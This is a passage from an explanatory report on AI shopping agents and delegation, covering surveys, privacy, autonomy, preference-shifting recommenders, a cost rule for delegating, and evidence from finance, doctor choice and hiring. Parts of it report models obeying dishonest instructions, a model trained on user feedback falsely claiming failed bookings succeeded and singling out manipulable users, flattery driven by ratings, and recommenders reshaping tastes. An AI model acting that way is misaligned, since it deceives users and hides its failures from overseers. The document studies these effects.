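Repeating the search catches the most mistakes, but it makes the user do the job they delegated. The short comparison is the best check here, and the user can make it only if the agent shows what it rejected. A product that shows only the chosen item and a total limits people to the glance. For a $12 pack of paper, though, the comparison would cost $2 and avoid an expected loss of at most $0.60, so the user would be right to skip it.

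An agent can also ask the user only when it is unsure. *Who Are We Recommending To?* recommends that systems estimate how likely an action is to satisfy the user and return to human oversight when confidence is low. This would save a lot of time if the estimates were accurate. But an agent that has interpreted "reliable" as "highly rated" may be very confident in a highly rated laptop, and so not ask. This method is therefore weakest against misunderstandings, which are a common cause of bad choices.

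Spot checks can easily miss an agent's mistakes. If an agent makes 50 small purchases a year and careful review would expose a mistake in 5% of them, a user who checks ten at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so finding none is weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

Outside auditors can do much better, because they can make thousands of test purchases and change the position, the badge or the operator's commission in each. Users would then have a reason to trust an agent without inspecting each choice. But an audit applies only to the version tested, and an update to one of the models in the ACES study changed which row it tended to choose. Auditors also can't know what a particular person wanted, so it makes sense to leave biases to them and have users focus on whether the product fits their needs.

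### The record behind a useful profile

Nearly all of these improvements require the system to store more information about the user. An agent will shop better if it has a record that the user has a gluten-free child, takes a train every day and runs short of money before payday. A log of rejected products also shows what the user considered and could not afford. Rothschild and colleagues list data use, security and consent among the concerns about giving agents this much sensitive information.

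OpenAI offers several privacy controls, but people could easily overestimate what each one removes.

| What the user does | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Turns off Memory in ChatGPT | Past chats, and whatever a dot has already remembered |
| Deletes all chats | Browser memories and cookies in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser |
| Uses a temporary chat | A copy that OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days for safety purposes |

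If the user turns Memory on again later, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats. Temporary chats don't add to memory, but they can draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off at the start. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI trains models on a person's data, including the actions a dot takes and the data from connected apps. Someone who wants to leave no trace therefore has to find several menus, and there is not yet a menu for individual dot memories.

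The Wallet's tokens keep the card number from the agent and the merchant, but the merchant still needs the order and a delivery address. An agent can limit what else it reveals, for example by asking a shop for laptops under 1.5 kg without mentioning the user's back injury that makes weight important.

Radlinski and colleagues wanted profiles written as text because people can understand them. However, a thief, an abusive partner with access to the phone or a lawyer in a custody case could understand them too, a risk that lists of numbers mostly avoid. Keeping the profile on the user's own device would reduce the number of people who could obtain it, but would be somewhat less convenient. Deleting details after the purchase that needed them would also reduce that number, though the agent would have to ask for them again next time.

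## What does delegating choices do to the person who delegates?

Few people yet let an agent spend their money. The agent orders that Stripe recorded over the Black Friday weekend of 2026 were equivalent to only 0.05% of the payments it had processed over the same days a year earlier. Far more people use AI to compare prices or collect ideas, and then choose for themselves. Most evidence about what delegation does to people therefore comes from experiments and from studies of weaker kinds of help, such as recommendations.

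### What people do and what they say they would do

Stripe's figure does not cover the whole market. Konrad (2026) reports in *Data* that Stripe's wallet for agents, Link, handled payments for about 200 agents in October 2026, including Meta's Muse, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use it for agent purchases. ChatGPT Wallet opened to a small group of subscribers two weeks before Black Friday, so the total may omit its purchases, though there were probably few. Even a total several times as large would be a tiny share of holiday spending.

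Use is growing quickly from this low base. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that spending through agents was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before. The number of shoppers using agents rose by 49%, and a third of the Black Friday users were new. For every 100 people who used an agent on the earlier Friday, about 149 did so on Black Friday, and about 50 of those were new, enough to account for the whole increase in shoppers. But people spend more on Black Friday with or without agents, so one week's growth is weak evidence of a lasting change. Stripe's head of economic research told the New York Times that the technology was three months old and that its users seemed to be coming back (Landymore).

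Surveys suggest much wider use of AI for shopping and very uneven trust in it. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. These figures probably come from different surveys. The 23% is from a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 US adults that Visa published in September 2026, according to *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026). The 54% is probably from Visa's yearly holiday survey, in which Morning Consult questions about 1,000 adults. Visa put the same measure at 47% in 2025.

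The 2026 holiday survey contains a second 54% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. It is the share of people who were comfortable letting AI suggest gift ideas (Money Talks News, *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?*, 2026), so it measures willingness rather than use.

Visa's stake in agent payments is also relevant to the trust figures, since 61% of respondents in the Harris Poll survey said they would trust Visa to manage purchases made by agents.

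Other surveys vary widely on how willing people are to use AI for shopping. Chain Store Age's *Artificial intelligence becomes mainstream shopping tool* reports that 80% of US respondents said they would be comfortable letting AI handle transactions, in a survey by Omnisend, which sells marketing software to online shops. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, according to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Yet 72% of Americans told Bank of America they did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*.

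Differences in wording and in who answered could explain much of this spread, so no single figure is very reliable. A change over time in answers to the same question is more informative. Bank of America asked its question in the same way in both years, and the share who did not plan to use AI rose from 49% to 72%. This is evidence against the idea that people grow steadily more willing to use AI as they get used to it. But the survey measured only intentions, and the bank had no data on whether people were using AI less.

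Actual behaviour is closer to what the cautious surveys found. AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis that Wahba cites. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that the few people who accept autonomous payments want them mainly for routine or cheap purchases, or under strict preset rules. Forrester also notes that it took Apple Pay more than a decade before one in four US online adults reported a recent purchase with it. Low adoption in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how many people will delegate purchases in 2036.

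### Do people check, and when do they resist?

People say they check what AI tells them. In a survey of 846 US consumers in late 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most users verify recommendations before they buy, especially for costly or health-related products. Both findings rely on people's own accounts, and someone who looked at one review may sincerely report having checked.

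In experiments, people who delegate check information less well. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) compares people who researched products with a conventional search engine to people who used a search tool built on a language model. Those using the language model finished faster, made fewer queries and enjoyed the experience more. They chose about as accurately as the other group when the model's information was right, but when it was wrong, they tended to rely on it anyway and chose worse.

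In a second experiment, the tool used colours to highlight statements that might be unreliable, and people spotted many more of the errors. So they were able to check, but without the highlighting they had no particular reason to doubt one sentence more than another. A user who sees only an agent's final choice has even fewer cues that something may be wrong.

People can also accept a poor recommendation when they have a better option in front of them. In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) report five experiments in which consumers often relied so heavily on an algorithm's recommendations that they chose inferior products. This is more worrying than the search experiment because these people already had the information they needed and only had to trust their own comparison over the algorithm's.

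Making people think before they see the answer can reduce such reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* by asking people to make meals healthier with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own decision first, and others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs lowest, so a company that competes on convenience has little reason to adopt them.

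In other circumstances, people resist help that would serve them well. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, describes an experiment on booking travel in which participants who were told that their choices could be predicted deliberately picked trips that went against their stated preferences. Bartholomew interprets this as a way of reasserting independence. With a real booking, the traveller would be paying for a worse holiday. Bartholomew doesn't report how many people did this or how much worse their trips were, so the study is better evidence that the reaction exists than that it is common.

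Earlier research found a similar reaction to human advice. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Fitzsimons and Lehmann found that unsolicited recommendations that contradicted people's first impressions could lead them towards the opposite choice. The reaction may therefore depend more on whether people feel pressured than on who gives the advice.

People seem to resist an algorithm less when they have a little control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect algorithm. People were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference how far they could adjust them. For an agent that shops, this suggests that an approval step could make people comfortable with delegating even if they rarely use it to catch mistakes. Their comfort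 would then be a poor measure of how well the step protects them.

### Dishonesty at one remove

Delegation can also affect how people treat others. It can create "moral distance", a gap between the person who wants a result and the act that produces it. A person who would not lie to a shop may be less troubled if an agent lies for them, particularly if they never asked it to.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In most of the studies, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and a higher reported number earned them more money. Nobody punished false reports, so the game measured how far people would cheat when they could get away with it.

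Some participants reported the rolls directly, while others delegated the reporting to a program through one of three interfaces. In one, they wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3". In another, they picked the program's training data, which could come from honest or dishonest reporters. In the third, they set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules and only 12% to 16% of those who used the dial. The money at stake was the same, but the methods differed in how plainly a person had to state the lie. Writing "if the roll is 3, report 6" spells it out, whereas turning a dial towards profit does not.

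People in the study also wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person to do the reporting. They did not consistently ask models to cheat more than they asked people. But the models were much more likely to obey a fully dishonest instruction, whereas many human agents refused even though refusing cost them money. Replacing a human assistant with a model can therefore remove someone who might refuse to cheat. Warnings in the models' instructions reduced this obedience but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly banned cheating in that particular task.

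Requests to shopping agents are more like the dial than the rules in Köbis and colleagues' main game. "Get me the lowest fare" and "get my money back for these shoes" state a goal and leave the method open, so an agent might claim a student discount the user isn't entitled to or falsely tell the shop that the shoes arrived damaged. The study's percentages don't transfer to shopping agents, because the game didn't involve shopping, the stakes were small and companies have since replaced the models. The same mechanism probably applies, though, because the vague instructions that made cheating easy in the game also make agents convenient.

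### The autonomy argument

So far, the harms have been bad choices and bad conduct. A philosophical argument says that delegation can harm a person even if the agent chooses perfectly and honestly. John Stuart Mill gave an early version in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that judgement and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice". His target was custom, but the reasoning applies to agents:

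1. People form some of their preferences by choosing, and do not have them beforehand.
2. When an agent picks the option, the person does not go through the choosing.
3. Nothing else in the person's life forms the same preferences instead.
4. A person who delegates can therefore end up with fewer preferences of their own.
5. Having preferences of one's own is worth something apart from getting good products.

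If all of this is right, the user of a perfect agent loses something valuable that no measure of satisfaction would detect.

The claim that choosing forms preferences is well supported. People learn about a product by comparing it with others. A laptop buyer, for example, might discover while comparing models that they dislike glossy screens. Choosing may also change what a person likes, apart from anything they learn by comparing.

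Psychologists long disagreed about this second effect, because a person who chooses a holiday in Greece and then rates Greece higher may have preferred it all along. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010) avoided this problem by having participants make a "blind" choice between holiday destinations, which their existing preferences could not guide. Participants rated the destinations before and after choosing. Their ratings rose for the places they believed they had picked, but not when a computer made the choice.

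The result for the computer is close to what the argument predicts about agents. But the participants made quick choices between places they were not going to visit. They also came to like one option more, which is much less than developing a taste.

How much choosing delegation removes depends on what the agent does. An agent that lists three laptops and their differences leaves some of the comparing to the user, while an agent that buys one leaves almost none. Without an agent, people often buy the same brand as last time or the first result on the page without deliberating. Mill would have objected to that too, and delegating those purchases doesn't take away any choosing the person was doing.

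The argument's weakest claim is that nothing else forms the same preferences, because people also find out what they like by using things. The owner of a laptop with a glossy screen will notice the reflections, no matter who picked it. An agent may even widen a person's experience by choosing something the person would have passed over. But the owner can't learn from use how the rejected laptops compare, and learning by use is very slow for purchases made once every five years.

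The argument also needs an account of what makes a preference someone's own. If the person only needs to be someone who would endorse the preference after thinking about it, a taste that began with an agent's choice can qualify, just as a taste for jazz that began with an older brother's records can. If its history also matters, much depends on whether the agent had a reason to produce the preference.

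### Printer paper, a novel and a gift

The argument fails at the start for printer paper. Most people want paper that feeds properly and doesn't cost much, and choosing between brands for twenty years would not give them a richer view. Bartholomew makes the best case on the other side, that even mundane shopping lets people exercise judgement, for example by buying fair-trade coffee. A buyer who cares about forests might likewise want recycled paper. But such a buyer can decide this once and give the agent a standing rule, which it will apply to every later order without the buyer having to choose again.

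A novel is a harder case because readers develop their taste over many books and do not know in advance what they will love. But they still read a novel that an agent picks, and reading probably shapes taste more than browsing does. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants whom a chatbot had steered towards sponsored books kept them about as often as other people kept theirs, which suggests that it matters little who chooses a single book.

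The loss is more plausible over years. Someone who browses learns what kinds of novel exist, tries first pages, abandons some books, and gradually becomes able to say why one book appeals and another does not. A reader whose agent always finds a good match may enjoy the books just as much but be less able to explain why. The agent's profile would then describe the reader's taste in more detail than the reader could, which would make it hard for the reader to correct.

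Bartholomew mentions that people who delegate may also lose the pleasure of anticipation. Waiting for a purchase can bring a lot of happiness, sometimes more than the purchase itself. A reader can still look forward to a book that someone else picked, but not if an agent orders it without telling them.

A gift shows that the giver thought about another person, and it is weaker evidence of that thought when an agent chooses it, even if the giver would have picked the same scarf. The autonomy argument mostly does not apply here, because the giver's own preferences are not at stake. According to Sataua, among people who did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, 42% gave personal or ethical reasons, 37% said it takes away the personal aspect of giving, and 26% did not trust the recommendations. A more accurate agent would not address the first two objections.

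Colleen Kirk, a professor of marketing whom Sataua interviewed, explains this through psychological ownership, the feeling of having a personal stake in something. Searching for and choosing a gift creates that feeling, which an agent can take away. Kirk's research found that people can feel guilty about using AI to write heartfelt messages, because the words no longer seem entirely theirs. She expects the same to apply to gifts.

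Many people also seem to expect recipients to mind if AI helps choose a gift. Money Talks News reports that in Visa's holiday survey, 65% of respondents would let AI help with their shopping, but 41% would not tell the recipient that AI had helped choose the gift. Few people would hide an agent's role in a routine purchase such as printer paper. Kirk suggests coming up with ideas first and then using AI to narrow them down, so that the giver still does the part that shows attention. Once the giver has chosen a scarf, neither person loses anything if an agent finds it in stock at the right price.

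### Delegating as a choice

One reply to the autonomy argument is that delegating is itself an autonomous act. A person who asks a friend to order for the table has made a choice about how to spend the evening. People hand decisions to doctors, accountants and spouses without anyone thinking less of their autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) argues that additional choices bring burdens, such as the effort of deciding and responsibility for the result, so it can be rational to prefer fewer.

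People also have limited attention. If an agent saves someone four hours of choosing a laptop, that person could spend the time deciding whether to change jobs. On this view, autonomy depends on whether people make the choices that matter to them, not on how many choices they make.

This reply is a strong answer to the claim that delegation is bad in itself, and it seems decisive for choosing printer paper. It is weaker in two situations.

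One case is a person who decided to delegate long ago and never reconsidered. Each handover can be sensible, yet together they can exceed what the person would have agreed to at the outset. The reply also assumes that people spend the freed attention on something they value more, but none of the experiments described here tracked what people did with the time.

Delegating can also weaken a person's ability to choose again later, and an autonomous decision to delegate stays autonomous only as long as the person could realistically reverse it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists in Poland before and after their centres introduced AI that helps to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so something else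 may have caused part of the fall, and choosing a laptop is not a trained clinical skill. Still, people who no longer know what a reasonable price is, or which questions to ask, would find it harder to start choosing for themselves again or to notice that their agent had started choosing badly.

### When the system can change what the person wants

Both sides of this dispute assume that the agent serves preferences that form independently of it. But an agent that interacts with someone for months can also influence those preferences, and it may score better if it does.

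*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains how a recommender can learn to change its users' preferences. Suppose the recommender is scored on a user's total satisfaction over a long period. Satisfaction depends on how well each item matches the user's preferences at the time, and those preferences depend partly on what the user has already seen. The system can therefore raise its score by finding items that suit the user better or by making the user easier to satisfy. If the second method raises the score more, a system that optimises over a long enough period will learn to use it. This requires no intention to manipulate anyone, because training favours whatever scores well.

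In symbols, let θ(t) stand for the user's preferences at step t and a(t) for the item shown. The system maximises

R(a(1), θ(1)) + R(a(2), θ(2)) + … + R(a(T), θ(T)),  where θ(t+1) depends on θ(t) and a(t)

R is the user's satisfaction with the item, and T is the number of steps over which the system plans. The formula does not require θ to stay fixed.

Suppose a viewer's enjoyment of documentaries is always 6 out of 10. Their enjoyment of angry political clips starts at 4 and rises by one point after each evening of watching them, up to 9. Ten evenings of documentaries total 60 points, while ten evenings of clips total 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 75.

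| Plan for ten evenings | Scored by tastes at the time | Scored by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 60 | 60 |
| Clips | 75 | 40 |

A system that considers only the next evening shows a documentary, because 6 points is more than 4. Over five evenings the two plans tie at 30 points, and over six or more the clips score higher. Better planning makes an agent more useful in other ways, but here it gives the system a reason to make the shift. The viewer's high ratings at the end are sincere, so a satisfaction survey would count the change as a success.

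It is hard to say whether the viewer is worse off, because they would have objected to the clips on the first evening but would be glad of them by the tenth. Many changes in taste are welcome, and someone who learns to enjoy opera after a few dull evenings would show the same pattern of numbers.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence its user's preferences. Every definition either allowed some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. For example, scoring everything by the user's original tastes would stop the system from exploiting the user, but it would also count a new love of opera as worthless. Planning over a shorter period partly helps, but it loses the benefits of planning further ahead.

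The 2022 paper proposes a more modest safeguard. Before release, engineers train a model on past records to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. They compare the predicted change with one they consider safe, such as how people's tastes would drift without the system's influence, and penalise the recommender if the two differ too much. In simulations, recommenders with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. But someone has to decide which changes are safe, and a company that profits from the shift has a conflict of interest.

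Williams, Carroll and colleagues extended the concern to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), training models to earn positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a model that helped with bookings learned to claim success when a booking had failed, because the user gave feedback before finding out. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, models could learn to recognise them and behave normally towards everyone else, which would hide the problem in an average over all users.

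Outside simulation, the best-supported assumption is that recommendations can influence preferences. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) gave people a system's predicted rating for a television show before they watched it, but secretly raised or lowered some of the predictions. People's own ratings after watching moved in the same direction. In a later study, the same group found that random recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay for songs. These experiments measured opinions within a single session, so the effects may not have lasted.

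Experiments on social media ran for longer, with mixed results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) re-ranked people's feeds on X for ten days to show more or less hostility towards political opponents, which moved their feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A ranking built to change attitudes can do so slightly, but switching between two ordinary rankings may affect attitudes too little to detect. Neither experiment tested a system that had learned to shift people's preferences because doing so increased its reward.

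In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Rewarding approval thus seems to have changed the model's behavior, but the episode does not show whether users came to want different things.

Shopping agents could be either more or less prone than feeds to changing their users' tastes. A feed gets thousands of reactions from each person and can quickly learn what shifts their tastes, whereas an agent that buys a laptop every few years gets almost none. But an agent that also orders food, music and clothes, keeps a memory for years and gets a rating after each purchase would have both the opportunity and the incentive to shift them. Its user would also see fewer alternatives than someone scrolling through a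 feed, and would have less chance to notice their tastes moving towards whatever was easiest for the agent to supply.

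## Which choices are safe to delegate?

People can lose much more by delegating some choices than others. A careless agent might waste $10 on printer paper, or put a family on a health plan that doesn't cover their doctor. Researchers on recommender systems have proposed two ways to tell these choices apart before a user delegates them.

### The delegation spectrum

*Who Are We Recommending To?* orders decisions along its delegation spectrum using three questions:

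- Can the person state their preferences in advance? A nonstop flight under $500 that lands before 6 pm is a complete instruction. A dress that suits a friend's wedding is not, because people work out what they want by looking at dresses.
- Can someone check the result against objective criteria? An agent can verify a battery's voltage, but not whether a novel will move its reader.
- How much is at stake, and can the person reverse the choice?

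Delegation works best when preferences are explicit, results are easy to check and stakes are low. As any of these worsens, the agent should increasingly just narrow the options and leave the final choice to the person. The paper rates eight examples:

| Decision | Preferences can be stated | Result can be checked | Stakes | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
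| Book a nonstop round trip under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium–high |
| Prepare a morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Find a gift for a sister's birthday | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Choose what to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Choose a dress for a summer wedding | Low | Low | Low | Minimal |
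| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The rating for health insurance is hard to reconcile with the others. The insurance plan matches the morning briefing on the first two questions and has much higher stakes, yet the paper assigns it more delegation. The paper also says that high-stakes choices demand human oversight even when preferences and results are fairly clear, and for insurance they are only moderately clear. An agent can check the premium and whether a plan covers the family's current doctor, but not whether it will cover the treatment someone turns out to need later.

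The spectrum is supposed to describe how much of a decision people can safely hand over, so an agent's ability to do most of the work doesn't justify a rating of "medium–high". An agent could do nearly all of the tedious work of comparing thirty plans and still leave the decision to the family. That arrangement would be sensible, and it could be what the rating refers to, since the paper lists both the agent and a human as the audience for this recommendation.

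Other ratings are puzzling too. The film and the dress have identical scores but different levels of delegation, and the gift has higher stakes than the dress but is delegated more. The three questions are useful, but the paper gives no procedure for combining the answers.

"Safe" can mean that an agent rarely chooses badly or that its bad choices do little harm. Delegating the choice of a film is safe in the second sense even if the agent is often wrong about what someone would enjoy tonight, because a dull film wastes one evening at most and the viewer can stop it after ten minutes. An agent that is excellent at picking insurance could still be dangerous if its rare mistakes are ruinous.

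### Transactions and content

Sun draws a simpler line between transactions, which people can delegate, and content, which they cannot. For transactions, Sun calls delegation "arguably preferable".

However, an agent can still pick the film that a person watches, so part of the task can be delegated even with content. Sun's distinction between content and transactions also doesn't help to decide whether an agent can safely choose insurance, a pension fund or an appointment with a surgeon. These are all transactions, as is buying printer paper, and the distinction doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be because it wasn't meant to measure risk. Buying a birthday gift is a transaction too, though part of the gift's value lies in choosing it.

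The delegation spectrum is therefore the better guide to safety, mainly because it includes stakes. But ratings of "high" and "low" aren't enough to determine whether the hours saved by delegating an insurance choice are worth the risk. It helps to express both the time saved and the risk in the same unit.

### A simple cost rule

Let T be the value of the time that delegating saves, p the chance that the agent makes an error, and L the cost of an error. Delegating pays if

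T > p · L

A person can also review the agent's choice. If the review costs c and catches a share d of the errors, the net gain is

T − c − p · (1 − d) · L

The figures in this table are illustrative, and the reviews catch 90% of errors.

| | Printer paper | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | $5 | $100 |
| Chance of an error | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of an error | $10 | $3,000 |
| Net gain without a review | $4 | −$200 |
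| Cost of a review | $3 | $40 |
| Net gain with a review | $1.90 | $30 |

An agent with the same error rate for both choices is worth using unsupervised for paper but not for insurance. Reviewing the insurance choice costs $40 and removes $270 of expected losses, which turns a loss into a small gain. For paper, a review costs more than it saves.

The rule also sets a maximum error rate for each choice. Ordering paper is worth delegating if the agent gets fewer than half the orders wrong. Delegating insurance without a review requires an error rate below 3.3%, but even the best agents in Visa's shopping test failed almost one run in five.

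Making an agent's errors less costly can work as well as making them less likely. Suppose a flight costs $450, or $490 with a full refund on cancellation. If the traveller would notice a wrong booking in time to cancel it, the refundable fare is worth buying whenever the agent's error rate exceeds 40/450, or about 9%. So an unreliable agent can be safe to use for bookings that the user can cancel.

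Part of a review can also be automatic. *EnvOS* (2026) tests how agents approve insurance claims when relevant information changes. In some runs, a panel showed the agent the current policy record, but not the correct amount, just before approval. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 1 of 10 claims entirely correctly without the panel and 9 of 10 with it. With so few cases, the true improvement could be anywhere from 37 to 92 percentage points. The panel took no human time, and a human reviewer might reasonably handle an error in one claim out of ten.

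So far the rule assumes that people choose perfectly when they choose for themselves, which is plainly false for insurance. People often buy financial products that are worse in every respect than others they could have had. If q is the chance that the person would get it wrong alone, the gain from delegating without a review becomes

T + (q − p) · L

If the family had a 15% chance of picking a bad plan by themselves, delegating to the agent with a 10% error rate would gain them $100 + 0.05 × $3,000 = $250, instead of losing them $200. When stakes are high, the time saved hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the agent or the person makes fewer costly mistakes. There is now evidence on this for several kinds of consequential choice, though it is rarely as direct as the formula requires.

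### Personal finance

More than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked AI for financial guidance, according to MIT Sloan (2026). *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied what would happen if people followed such guidance. The study collected real people's prompts, gave them to models including GPT-5.2, and applied the advice to simulated people over lifetimes that included job losses and market slumps.

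The advice was mostly good by the standards of economic theory. It moved people towards diversified share funds, a smaller proportion of shares as they aged, and larger savings buffers. MIT Sloan reports that following it gave nearly everyone over 30 a sizeable buffer. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, economists have long recommended these habits, but few people practise them. On this evidence, a model's plan would probably be better than what many households do by default.

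However, no real savings were at stake in the study. It compares the advice with a theoretical model of sensible behaviour, which is an imperfect standard, and not with how real households fared, so it has no error rate in the sense of the cost rule.

In *AI Financial Advice*, recommendations varied with gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. The paper estimates that the resulting gaps in wealth reach about 4–6% by age 60, or $20,000 to $30,000 for someone who would otherwise have $500,000. Men's prompts tended to draw more aggressive investment advice and lead to higher simulated wealth.

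About two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended share holdings came from differences in what men and women wrote. Some of that may be legitimate, since a person who asks for safety should get safer advice. The other third came from gender labels that researchers added to otherwise identical prompts. Users can't correct the labels' effect by writing a better request, and they would have no reason to suspect it because they see only their own advice.

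Financial mistakes can also take years to appear. If an agent picks a fund with an extra annual fee of 0.5%, a lump sum will be worth about 14% less after 30 years than it would have been without that fee (1 − 0.995³⁰), but half a percentage point looks trivial on an approval screen. Fees are easy to check if the reviewer knows to look for them, so an agent could safely do much of the work of choosing funds under a fixed rule such as "only broad index funds with fees below 0.2%".

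### Choosing a doctor

Asking an assistant which doctor to book can have serious consequences, and the choice also affects the doctors. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) gave seven models, six small open ones and GPT-4o-mini, sets of five invented family doctors and asked them to pick one for a patient. The study randomised each doctor's rating, fee, experience, position in the list and name, with the name signalling gender and ethnicity. The models produced 40,068 usable responses.

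Each of the five doctors had a 20% chance of selection on average. Raising the patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased that chance by 31.4 percentage points, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 reduced it by 20.0. Twenty extra years in practice added only 2.1 points, and an affiliation with a university hospital made no clear difference. A high patient rating may reflect a friendly receptionist as much as a correct diagnosis, so relying on this proxy could lead a patient with a complicated illness to the wrong doctor. The study can't show whether it would, since the doctors were invented and nobody received treatment.

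Doctors with female names gained 2.5 points over those with male names. Compared with White-signalled names, South Asian names gained 2.9 points, Hispanic names 2.8 and Black names 1.3, while East Asian names made no clear difference. Experiments on people have found discrimination in the opposite direction. In terms of fees, Gillani and Baig found that a female name was worth the same as a $12.50 discount, and first place in the list was worth $11 compared with the average of the other places.

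Gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of the models' stated reasons. A patient who read the explanation carefully would have learned about the ratings and fees but nothing about the names.

The exact figures may be unreliable because choices also differed between names within the same group, so some of the effect may come from particular names. The direction of the effect may also not carry over to stronger models. In a small pilot with four Claude models and 50 sets of doctors, the models chose East Asian names 31–36% of the time, White names 12–19% and Black names 9–13%. The pilot is too small to establish much, but it suggests that the preferences measured in one model are a poor predictor of those in another.

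A definite criterion seemed to reduce some irrelevant influences. First place in the list was worth $39 when the patient was new in town, but neither first place nor a female name had a measurable effect when the patient was uninsured and paying out of pocket. Some of the ethnicity effects remained. Agents in the ACES shop also relied less on badges when they knew that the user cared about price. A patient who says exactly what they need may therefore get a fairer comparison as well as a more suitable doctor.

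### Hiring

The best evidence with real stakes comes from recruitment. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the company received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers 53,660 that the researchers randomly assigned to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

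Of the applicants who spoke to the AI, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those who spoke to a person, a difference of about one offer per hundred applicants. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in one for at least a month, and those hired were no less productive. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to the AI's interviews, which covered more topics and drew out more relevant information.

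Applicants did not seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. When they had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and the rate of reported gender discrimination was 3.30% with the AI and 5.98% with human interviewers. However, 7% of AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company after the study finished, though the researchers had registered the study in advance.

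The agent clearly outperformed people here, but the company delegated only the interview and kept the hiring decision. The result supports the arrangement recommended for high stakes on the delegation spectrum, where the agent gathers information and a person decides, but it isn't evidence that an agent should decide whom to hire.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar division of labour for junior technical jobs. In the first experiment, some recruiters saw only CVs and an automated score for each, while others also saw a report from an AI interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which group had picked each candidate then held the final interview. Candidates picked with the AI report passed 46% of the time, compared with 29% for those picked without it. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, and could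 plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. In a second experiment, the gain was 20 points, which could be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the AI interviews.

The report helped partly because some applicants exaggerate their skills on their CVs. About 21% of the applicants who finished the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. The AI seems to make few errors on the narrow question of whether a candidate has shown any proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 interviews agreed with 96.1% of its judgments on this question.

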